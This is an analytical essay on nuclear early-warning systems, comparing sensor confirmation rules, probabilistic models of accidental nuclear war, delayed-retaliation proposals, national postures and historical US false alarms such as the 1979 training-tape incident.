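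Under an "either suffices" rule, the system misses an attack only if both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But a false alarm from either sensor now causes the system to give a false alarm. A third option is to install three sensors and require any two to agree. The chance of detection is then 3 × d² × (1 − d) + d³. The first term covers the three ways exactly two sensors can detect the attack, and the second covers the case where all three do. Replacing d with f gives the false-alarm rate.

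| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms, independent sensors | False alarms, 1 in 20 with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 9 a year | 9 a year |
| Both must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 114 years | 1 in 2 years |
| Either suffices | 1 in 10,000 | 18 a year | 17 a year |
| Two of three | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 38 years | 1 in 2 years |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree lowers both the risk of missing an attack and the risk of a false alarm, compared with relying on a single sensor. The common cause of false alarms removes most of the reduction in false alarms, but the two-of-three rule still does better on both risks. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, claims that nobody can lower either risk without raising the other. That is true for a designer who can only adjust one sensor's threshold,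 but not for one who can add evidence from other sensors.

The United States may once have used a version of a two-of-three rule. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) model of accidental war quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command. Blair said that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (the prior judgment of how likely an attack was), and that any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning.

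In a crisis, the intelligence vote is positive before any sensor reports, so an alarm from either of the two sensors is enough to satisfy the voting rule. False alarms in the example rise from one in 38 years to 18 a year. A crisis does make an attack more likely, and Bayes' rule accounts for that through a higher base rate. Counting tension as equal to a sensor alarm raises the odds of an attack much further, multiplying them by d ÷ f, which is 990 in the example, however mild the crisis.

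Blair also reported that, in a crisis, NORAD would have counted the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. An unexplained radar failure and the intelligence vote could then together have produced a high-confidence warning, even though no sensor had reported a missile. Russia may also have relaxed its practice when tensions were high. Barrett and colleagues cite an account in which Russian radars alone could trigger a missile-attack signal, though the criteria were stricter and the tracking time longer to compensate.

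### Whether more checks can make a system less safe

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can reduce safety. Writing about guards at nuclear sites, he described three ways this could happen. An extra component can introduce a fault that disables the others, as when an additional guard turns out to be working for the thieves. People who know that someone else is checking may be less careful themselves. And an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

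All three apply to warning systems. Adding a computer to compare two sensors gives them a common point of failure. Careless checking has an effect similar to the overlap in the example. Suppose a second crew would confirm one false alarm in 1,000 when working alone, but confirms one in 20 when it knows that the first crew has reported an attack. When both crews report an attack, the probability that it is real is then about 2 percent, even if their equipment is completely separate.

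The third mechanism is harder for an engineer to fix. In the example with the one-in-20 overlap, requiring two sensors makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. But if leaders became more than 20 times as likely to launch on a confirmed alarm as on an unconfirmed one, the risk of an accidental launch would increase. This is plausible, because confirmation is meant to make an alarm believable.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" take the opposing view. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited overlapping checks by well-trained people with helping to keep accidents rare. Their evidence shows that redundancy can work in a dangerous and hurried setting. But carrier crews launch and recover aircraft constantly, so they learn quickly when a check has failed. Warning crews have never had a real nuclear attack to learn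 from, so a check that has stopped working could go unnoticed for years.

Another reply is that Sagan's argument applies mainly to poorly separated backups. The training-tape alarm ended because officers could check data the tape had not contaminated, and removing that second source would not have made anyone safer. This seems right, but the point about risk-taking still applies, even to perfectly independent sensors.

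### Two models from the 1980s

Marsh modelled the American warning system as a sequence of events between a missile's launch and its impact: the first detection, an assessment, a second detection by another kind of sensor, the conferences and the president's decision. She assumed that radars would confirm a land-based missile between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, well before the 15 minutes that other sources imply. If carrying out a launch order took three minutes, a president who waited for that confirmation would have between 17.5 and 20.5 minutes to decide. For a missile from a nearby submarine, waiting for confirmation would leave between zero and 2.5 minutes.

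Marsh estimated how long an accidental war would take to occur under two policies. Under launch on warning, as she defined it, a president could act on one kind of sensor. She counted six false alarms that had led to threat assessment conferences and took the rate to be one a year. If the president launched every time, the expected wait for an accidental war would be one year. Marsh presented this wait as a lower bound, since an alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

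Launch under attack required two kinds of sensor to agree. Marsh assumed that false alarms occur independently and at random, at a constant average rate of one a year. To meet this requirement, two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other, which is the half-hour missile flight minus three minutes for launching. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that a second alarm follows the first that closely is 27 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.00005. The expected wait for such a pair is 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is about 58,400 years.

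Marsh called these figures lower bounds too, because she had not excluded pairs of false alarms from the same kind of sensor, but that holds only if the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in 20 appeared on both kinds of sensor, a double alarm would come about every 20 years. If one in 1,000 did, it would come about every 1,000 years. The figure of 19,467 years therefore comes mostly from assuming independence. An accidental war would still require the two false tracks to match and a president to order a launch, so the wait for a war could be much longer than the wait for a double alarm.

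Her data also have flaws. She divided by six years although the table of conferences covers seven, but this makes little difference. More seriously, she wrote that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, but one of those conferences, in March 1980, was prompted by real Soviet missiles.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from alarm to launch and reached a much more alarming result. They concluded that in a major crisis there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless a country adopted launch on warning. Using NORAD's data, they estimated that under that policy there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

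In this kind of model, the outcome depends on whether officers can resolve an alarm before the launch deadline. Later modellers took an average resolution time of about 3.5 minutes from Wallace, Crissey and Sennott's work. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with that average, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w ÷ 3.5).

A rough reconstruction shows how a figure like 50 percent can arise. The highest yearly count of display conferences in NORAD's data is 255, which would mean about 21 in a 30-day crisis. If about 3 percent of these were still unresolved after a 12-minute deadline, the chance of at least one unresolved conference during the crisis would be 49 percent. That chance rises to 99 percent with a five-minute deadline and falls to 7 percent with a 20-minute deadline.

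The formula depends only on the ratio of the deadline to the resolution time, so halving the time officers need has the same effect as doubling the time they have. If AI could cut the average resolution time from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, the chance with a 12-minute deadline would fall from 49 percent to about 2 percent. This is the strongest argument for faster processing in the models, but it fails where officers are waiting for a radar to detect something or where the deadline is effectively zero.

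The reconstruction's accuracy depends on how it defines a false alarm. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every display conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, when routine checks ended most of them. She also objected that they treated retaliation as automatic once the deadline passed. At her own rate of one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis is 8 percent, including alarms resolved in time.

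### The 2013 fault tree

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. For a mistaken launch to happen, a serious false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the national leader, and the leader has to order the launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm that nobody resolves in time can also reach the leader.

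Barrett and colleagues included the second source in the tree as a policy, assuming that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but only one in a crisis, because leaders would then want to react faster. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range. Several of these ranges mostly reflect how little is known about the inputs.

| Input | Values used | Basis |
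|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Cuba in 1962, as one crisis in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba in 1962 |
| Rate of false alarms | US rates, also applied to Russia | Records from 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Models from the 1980s |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | Average of one-third | One case, in Russia in 1995, with no launch |
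| The same chance in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |
| Share of alarms that point to land-based missiles | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | Judgment |

The median estimate in the June 2013 preprint was a 0.9 percent chance of accidental war each year, and the mean was 2 percent. The 90 percent range ran from 0.02 percent to 7 percent, a factor of 350. Barrett and colleagues also tried a version in which leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times. The median then fell to 0.3 percent, and the range ran from 0.001 percent to 5 percent, a factor of 5,000.

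They tested two ways of giving leaders more time or removing the pressure to launch. In one, missile submarines stay far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the other, forces spend half the time on lowered alert, on a schedule the opponent cannot detect. The table gives the median yearly probability of accidental war.

| Measure | If leaders might launch in calm times | If they would launch only in a crisis |
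|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The submarine result is informative because the benefit comes from the extra minutes, which let officers resolve more alarms before the deadline. It still assumes that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, which Barrett and colleagues said needed checking against data. The result for lowered alert follows almost directly from their assumption that a false alarm could not lead to a launch while alert is lowered. Under that assumption, halving the time at full alert roughly halves the risk.

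The most influential guess is how likely leaders would be to launch on a serious false alarm during a crisis. Drawing that chance evenly from 0 to 100 percent gives an average of 50 percent. If leaders would launch on only 1 in 100 such alarms, the part of the risk that comes from crises would be about 50 times smaller. Barrett and colleagues listed this chance among the inputs that most affected the result, along with decision times, the number of serious alarms and the split between land-based and submarine missiles.

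The rate of serious alarms that Barrett and colleagues used is probably too high for calm times. They describe a threat assessment conference as a case where a second kind of sensor has confirmed the first. But they took the rate from the same conferences that Marsh counted, and by her account no confirmation had come in those cases. Other assumptions may lower the estimate, since the tree leaves out many possible failures. Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends.

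Their method also underestimates the benefit of anything that reduces false alarms. They estimated the chance that officers would pass a serious alarm up to the leader from the number of past alarms, none of which officers had passed up. With n past alarms, this estimate averages 1 ÷ (n + 2). Fewer past alarms would therefore raise the estimated danger of each one, offsetting part of the gain. A real safeguard that filtered out false alarms would not make the remaining alarms more dangerous.

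We cannot tell from history which figures are right. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly probability above about 8 percent. They also noted that their median was close to the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of about a 1 percent chance per year that deterrence fails from any cause. This agreement is weak confirmation because the models share inputs. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and their decision times from Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that an in-depth analysis of this kind for nuclear deterrence still needs significant research.

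All these estimates concern false alarms that lead to war. They cannot show how long leaders should wait for a second source, because a system that never launched would score perfectly on them. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) models both the risk of an accidental strike and the risk of being unable to respond. It compares four policies, from launching after the first impact to launching on warning, and proposes a way to compute both probabilities for each. For the probability of being unable to respond, it includes a rough analysis of how many forces would survive an attack.

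*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which Paté-Cornell wrote with Blum, models when an intelligence analyst should warn a leader of a possible attack. After seeing some signals, which may be independent or correlated, the analyst can warn the leader now or wait to learn more. The better choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving, because a second report is worth waiting for only if it arrives while the leader can still use it.

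## What waiting costs: deterrence, vulnerable forces and deception

A warning system that collects more evidence before raising or dismissing an alarm runs a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each sensor reading, the system reports an attack if the odds of one are above an upper threshold, dismisses the alarm if they are below a lower threshold, and otherwise takes another reading. Moving the thresholds apart makes both false alarms and missed attacks rarer, but the system then needs more readings, which take time.

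### How many readings are enough

The odds of an attack are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. In the earlier example, sensors detect 99 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 hours, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990.

| Independent alarms | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
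| None | 0.000001 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| One | 0.00099 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Two | 0.98 to 1 | 49.5% |
| Three | 970 to 1 | 99.9% |

Reaching an upper threshold of 99 percent therefore takes three alarms. Three false alarms would coincide about once in 114,000 years, compared with once in 114 years for two. In a crisis severe enough to raise the base rate to one in 1,000, two alarms would be enough to pass the threshold.

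The lower threshold determines how many real attacks the system dismisses. A reading that detects nothing divides the odds of an attack by about 100. A system that dismisses an alarm after one such reading will dismiss about one real attack in 100, because each sensor misses about that share. If it waits for a second negative reading, it will dismiss about one in 10,000, but every false alarm will take longer to clear.

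Repeated scans by the same sensor add much less. Suppose that glare that has triggered a false alarm on a satellite once has a 95 percent chance of triggering another on the next scan. A repeated alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04, so about 170 repeats would be needed to equal one independent alarm.

### Whether they can arrive in time

For a missile launched from Russian territory, infrared light and radar echoes are the only evidence available before the president's last chance to order a launch, at about minute 23. The flash of a nuclear explosion would be a third kind of evidence, but it would come after that deadline. Starting from peacetime odds, the example system's estimated probability of a real attack would be about 50 percent at the deadline and would pass 99 percent only after the first warhead exploded.

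A second satellite could report by minute 3, but its reading is independent only if the same glare could not cause a false alarm on both satellites. A missile from a nearby submarine may leave no time to get even two readings and act on them.

Real evidence could be much stronger than a factor of 990. Two hundred radar tracks heading for missile fields have few natural explanations, but a fault or an exercise inside the computers could still produce them. The training tape that fooled NORAD in 1979 showed 250 missiles and then 2,200, so a large number of missiles helps to rule out sunlight but doesn't help to rule out a software problem.

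### What a late launch would lose

How sure a president should be before launching depends on what waiting would cost. Launching before the warheads land makes sense only if:

odds of an attack > harm of launching on a false alarm ÷ extra harm of waiting in a real attack

If a mistaken launch would be 1,000 times worse than the losses from waiting, the odds that the attack is real must exceed 1,000 to 1 to justify launching, and even three alarms in the example fall just short. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows that critics of delay have to establish that waiting through a real attack would lose a great deal.

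The official case for speed comes from a study that Congress requested. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, identified three situations in which the United States might benefit from using nuclear weapons quickly:

- An enemy has already used nuclear weapons, perhaps in a regional war, and a prompt reply might deter further strikes.
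- An enemy still has weapons that the United States could destroy before their use.
- An attack is about to destroy US forces or cut them off from command.

A rule about confirming missile warnings matters mainly in the third situation, which the study calls the most dangerous but least likely. In the first, leaders would have hours or days. In the second, they might have only minutes, but the weapons would still be on the ground, so the decision would depend more on intelligence about the enemy's plans than on sensor reports of missiles in flight.

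Even in the third situation, Chambers and colleagues expected most of the pressure to fall on land-based missiles, because submarines on patrol are very likely to survive an attack. They still advised against giving up prompt launch, which they thought made an enemy's planning harder.

In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of MIT simulated Russian strikes on the 400 US silos to estimate how many land-based missiles would be lost. They ran four sizes of attack 10,000 times each, assuming that every Russian missile worked and that no explosion disturbed another incoming warhead. Both assumptions favour the attacker. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 US missiles survived. When Russia fired every ballistic missile it had deployed, about 102 survived. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines and hundreds more for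 its bombers.

They argued that the surviving missiles would also have fewer targets. Before an attack, US planners would need about 300 of the 400 land-based missiles for Russian silos and nuclear bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack those silos would be empty, so 102 surviving missiles could cover the targets assigned to the original 100. The argument is weaker for a partial attack, because US planners would still want to destroy the missiles left in Russian silos.

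*Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a War on the Rocks article defending the present policy, describes a danger that a simulation of a single strike leaves out. If US missiles were off alert, Russia could strike once, use satellites to find the surviving silos, and strike those again, so it would need fewer warheads for the first wave. This is a good argument against taking missiles off alert but a weaker one against waiting for confirmation, because missiles still on alert could launch between the two waves if someone was alive to give the order and the order could get through.

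### Ordering retaliation now and carrying it out later

The loss of the president or the command network is a more serious objection to delay, because submarines that survive an attack still need orders. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, expected that it would be very difficult to get a valid decision from a successor if the president died before acting. His paper *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019) proposed an option called "decide under attack". The president would order retaliation during the warning, but submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out a few hours later. The president could cancel the order if the alarm proved false, but the forces would go ahead if the president had died and the network was gone.

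| | Launch at once | Give no order | Order now, carry out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Retaliation | Perhaps no retaliation, if the president dies | Retaliation within hours, even if the president dies |
| The alarm is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld would keep immediate launch for cases where the president was certain. He also answered the objection that bombers already provide a delay because their crews can turn back. He wrote that bombers carry only a small part of the US force, that they are rarely on alert, and that their communications might fail.

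Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Prove It Before You Use It* and wanted the delayed order to replace launch under attack. They begin with an invented case set in 2028, in which a sergeant at a warning station receives an alert from a machine-learning system. He used to check alerts against the raw sensor data, but he can't access those data with the new software, and he has less than two minutes to report.

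They expected machine learning to make such alerts harder to judge. Real examples are scarce, so engineers would train the software partly on simulations, which are only as good as the intelligence about enemy missiles. Software trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Automation bias might also grow, because the system would correctly report no attack almost every day.

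Under their plan, the president could tailor the order to the strength of the evidence. If the warning was doubtful, submarines and land-based missiles might prepare while the bombers stayed on the ground to avoid alarming the other side. If the warning was stronger, the bombers could take off too. Operators would keep checking the alert after reporting it, and retaliation would wait for more sensor reports or for confirmation that weapons had landed. The delay of a few hours would leave time for the third independent reading that arrives too late under launch on warning.

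That reading would come from the satellites that detect nuclear explosions, which the US military has not always treated as important. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, who both worked on nuclear command or detection, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2018 that this mission had once ranked 14th out of 15 space priorities. They also complained of a "silent sensor syndrome", in which ground software misses more explosions because it requires several sensors to agree before it reports one. A country that moved to delayed retaliation would have to fix these problems.

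The plan's main danger is that a cancellation might not get through. Winnefeld thought this would require a false warning, a presidential order and the loss of either the whole command network or a president with no available successor, all in peacetime. He called the odds minuscule, which is true if these events are unrelated, but one enemy could cause several of them. Falcone and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might send a convincing false signal through several systems, wait for the order and then disrupt communications. They argued that other channels would still work because no bombs would have fallen, and that people would have hours to use them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

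A president might also order retaliation more readily if it seemed reversible. Suppose a president would order an immediate launch in response to one false alarm in 100, but a delayed launch in response to one in two. The delayed option would be safer only if fewer than one in 50 cancellations failed. That looks feasible in peacetime, though the cancellation would have to reach every submarine and bomber that had received the order.

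### Enemies who know the rule

An enemy might be more willing to attack a country it expects to hesitate. Chambers and colleagues worried that an adversary might use a nuclear weapon in a regional war in the hope of paralysing its opponents' decisions. The argument dates back at least to President Jimmy Carter's administration, when the Defense Department supported launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. A critic within the same administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes but argued that policy should not require it.

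Montoya and Kemp reply that the United States would retaliate after any real attack, so the option to launch early makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. They assume that somebody could still give the order after an attack. A delayed order would cover the case where nobody could, but it deters only enemies who know about it, so Winnefeld wanted the policy to be public.

If an enemy knows that a response requires two kinds of sensor, it has a reason to disable one of them. Montoya and Kemp point out that without satellites the United States could not meet its own two-source requirement, and that it is unclear whether one source would then be enough. Decision-makers would have only the later radar warning and would also have to work out why the satellites had failed. A sensible rule would treat the failure itself as evidence, weighted by how much more often satellites fail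 during attacks than at other times. One failed satellite would barely change the odds of an attack, but several unexplained failures within minutes would raise them sharply.

Some weapons could avoid both kinds of sensor. Montoya and Kemp name cruise missiles and hypersonic vehicles, which current American warning sensors may fail to detect. Neither a confirmation rule nor launch on warning would help against an undetected attack, because there would be no warning to confirm or act on. Only forces that can survive a first strike offer protection in that case.

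Deception is a particular problem for a system that displays benign explanations. Nuño and Standley argued that an enemy could exploit a watch officer's belief that a surprise attack is unlikely and tendency to look for harmless causes. The enemy might persuade operators that an explosion was natural, or stage a series of false alarms to make them reluctant to report a real one. They recommended training crews with unannounced exercises that combine cyberattacks, misinformation and a simulated strike. A published War on the Rocks response interpreted this advice as a way to make launch on warning easier. Crews could also use this training to practise confirming an alarm while someone is trying to mislead them.

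The value of a benign explanation depends on whether an enemy could stage it. Suppose a country announces a test launch in one hour out of 1,000, and sensors always detect the test. If attackers never used such announcements as cover, an alarm that matched one would be no evidence of an attack. If they always did, the alarm would multiply the odds of an attack by 990, the same as it would without an announcement.

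A display that lists possible harmless causes of an alarm should therefore separate evidence that an enemy controls, such as announcements and exercise schedules, from evidence that it would find hard to fake, such as a replay of raw data on a separate computer or a radar that has a clear view and detects nothing. Only hard-to-fake evidence should be enough to dismiss an alarm, though the rest can justify further checking.

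Deception can also make a harmless situation look like an attack. Falcone and colleagues expected a major nuclear power to hide real missiles, and a terrorist group or weaker state to fake an attack that might start a war between others. A slower system is more exposed to hidden missiles but less exposed to fake ones. If enough forces would survive a first strike, a country deceived into waiting would lose its vulnerable missiles, whereas one deceived into launching could start an unintended nuclear war.

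### How three countries approach the choice

A country that doubts its forces would survive an attack has more to lose by waiting, so it has a reason to accept weaker evidence. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly predicted in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the countries least sure of their ability to retaliate would accept the riskiest automation. The postures of the United States, Russia and China fit this pattern only roughly.

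| Country | Launch before impact | Two-source confirmation | What affects its ability to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keeps the option but said in 2022 that it does not rely on it | Required before a launch | Submarines and some silo missiles would survive |
| Russia | Has reportedly automated the retargeting of its missiles | Possibly relaxed in a crisis | A reported backup system for retaliation |
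| China | Has sensors that would allow it, according to the Pentagon | Probably absent | Officials fear a disarming first strike |

American defenders and critics of prompt launch disagree less than their language suggests. The National Interest's *Deterrence Assurance*, which defends land-based missiles, cites former heads of Strategic Command as saying that the United States would not launch without dual confirmation. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that US forces can withstand an initial attack. The two sides still disagree about whether a president should be able to launch in the few minutes between radar confirmation and impact.

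Much of the evidence on Russia comes from former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ. Several described a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which leaders would activate in a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground movement would detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would then check for contact with the military General Staff. If no order to halt came within about 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union never put such a system into service.

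Horowitz and colleagues say that Perimeter, notorious as a step towards automated nuclear war, was meant to let Soviet leaders wait. Knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died, they would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. This purpose also helps to explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, since secrecy would make little sense if the aim were to deter Americans. Winnefeld's plan uses similar logic, although the president would have to give an order first.

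China may be putting speed ahead of confirmation. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China's early-warning system probably lacks two-source confirmation, although the country could adopt it because it has both infrared satellites and large radars. The 2020 edition of a Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms, and a weapons research director won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose writers worried mainly about missed attacks.

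Chinese researchers study false alarms mostly as a technical problem. Some have analysed natural sources of false alarms in infrared satellites, and others have proposed combining several scans before reporting a target. Combining scans reduces random noise but does little about a cause that persists across scans. Other researchers want to use machine learning to merge data from many sensors into one assessment. Richter and Tom warn that operators may then be unable to trace a detection back to separate sources, and may rely on the merged assessment when time is short.

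However, a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 in arguing against automated retaliation, and a retired senior colonel warned in 2024 that keeping nuclear forces at higher readiness would produce more false alarms. Richter and Tom say high confidence is not possible. They would reconsider if merged data played only an advisory role, if separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or if Chinese leaders discussed false alarms more openly.

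Published research may not accurately reflect secret procedures. The Pentagon is also seeking software to merge many sources of missile data, and an analyst who saw only that request might conclude that the United States was abandoning two-source confirmation too. The evidence for China is stronger because military doctrine emphasizes speed as well as engineering papers doing so, but it still makes that conclusion only probable.

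### Whether automation makes threats more convincing

A state might also prefer speed because it wants to frighten an opponent. If a computer will launch as soon as a sensor reports an attack, the opponent cannot hope that a leader will lose their nerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* with three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Vladimir Putin threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

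In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each saw one of the two nuclear threats. On average, those who saw the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out about 12 percentage points higher than those who saw the non-automated one, and the chance of an accidental nuclear strike about 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin was 20 percent with automation and 11 percent without it.

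In the automated version, Schwartz and Horowitz had written that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They removed this wording for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment involved 117 members of Parliament, who saw both threats in random order. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39 percent in each case, and their estimates of the risk of accidents did not differ significantly. Even so, their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to a machine.

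These results give a state some reason to automate its threats, although Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend it. The results are less relevant to early warning, because the experiments tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first in support of an invasion. A hold on escalation concerns retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is credible for other reasons if submarines survive. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to prove, as Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019, because the automation would be in software that an opponent cannot inspect.

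## The record of nuclear warning systems

The earlier examples used invented sensor error rates. Real counts exist for the United States around 1980, but the two quoted most often seem to contradict each other. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article against launch on warning, reports 20,784 false indications of a missile attack from 1977 to 1984, of which just over 5 percent were serious enough for a second look. It takes these figures from a 1986 newsletter by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reports 1,500 to 2,000 missile display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980. Fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America.

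### What the counts include

American officers confer about a warning at three levels, and display conferences are the lowest. The first four rows below come from Hart and Goldwater, who had NORAD's figures.

| Event | Period | Number | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1979 | 1,544 | 1,544 |
| Routine display conferences | January to June 1980 | 2,159 | About 4,300 |
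| Display conferences over possible threats | 1979 | 78 | 78 |
| Display conferences over possible threats | January to June 1980 | 69 | About 140 |
| Display conferences, according to Barrett and colleagues | 1977 to 1983 | Not given | 43 to 255 |
| "False indications" | 1977 to 1984 | 20,784 | About 2,600 |
| "False indications" needing a second look | 1977 to 1984 | Just over 1,000 | About 130 |

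Podvig's round figures are too low for 1980, when officers held more than 2,000 routine conferences in six months. The range of 43 to 255 in the supplement by Barrett and colleagues must count only possible threats, because the routine conferences ran into the thousands. The figure of 20,784 probably combines routine conferences and possible threats, because its yearly average is similar in scale to the number of routine conferences, and the part that needed a second look falls within the range for possible threats. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, but it reconciles them.

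If that is right, "false indications of a missile attack" is a misleading label for most of the 20,784 events. Hart and Goldwater say the routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous launches. Either sensors had picked up a real physical phenomenon, or crews had moved or reconfigured a sensor and wanted to warn the other posts that it might produce odd data.

The counts also leave out false information sent out by computers or communications equipment, the kind of error that caused the two most famous American alarms. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that this happened perhaps two or three times a year. NORAD kept no record of these incidents before June 1980.

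Officers escalated only four alarms to a threat assessment conference, the second level, from January 1979 to June 1980. Two of these began with real objects on worrying paths. One, in March 1980, was a Soviet training launch. The other came on 3 October 1979, when a coastal radar at Mount Hebo detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and the system reported a missile launched from a submarine. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. He wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

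The other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from NORAD's computers. None of the four came from sunlight, fires or other natural heat. The satellites picked up such things constantly, but duty officers were already good at dismissing them. Software that sorts infrared signatures more accurately would have saved work at the lowest level, but it would not have prevented any of the four alarms that went higher.

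*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth such conference, on 6 June 1980, but this seems to be a mistake. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the alarm from reaching that level. The GAO report also attributes the October alarm to the Mount Hebo radar in one passage, and the March alarm to the same radar in another.

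### Echoes from the Moon, 1960

In October 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. People quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Radars of this type gave about 15 minutes' notice of impact. The United States did not yet have infrared warning satellites in service, so it could not check the radar report by looking for heat from rocket engines.

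A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return, which is about 2.6 seconds for the Moon and less than 0.03 seconds for a missile 4,000 kilometres away. But a radar that sends out many pulses a second can match a late echo to a recent pulse, which makes the object appear far too close. Comparing the direction of the echoes with the Moon's position would have been a good way to check their source.

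The Archive's short account does not mention who thought of the Moon or any change that followed. The case still shows that a list of benign explanations is limited to those someone has thought of. The Moon's position is predictable years ahead, so an engineer could easily have listed it, but only after someone had realised that a missile radar could detect it.

### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

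On 9 November 1979, screens showed a massive Soviet attack at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command center, its alternate in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that this did not look like a local glitch, because all four posts showed it. However, all four were displaying data from NORAD's computers.

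NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live display. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was scheduled and ran on a backup system that was supposed to be off line. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure, so the exact cause remains unknown. The incident is usually blamed on somebody loading a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion of what happened.

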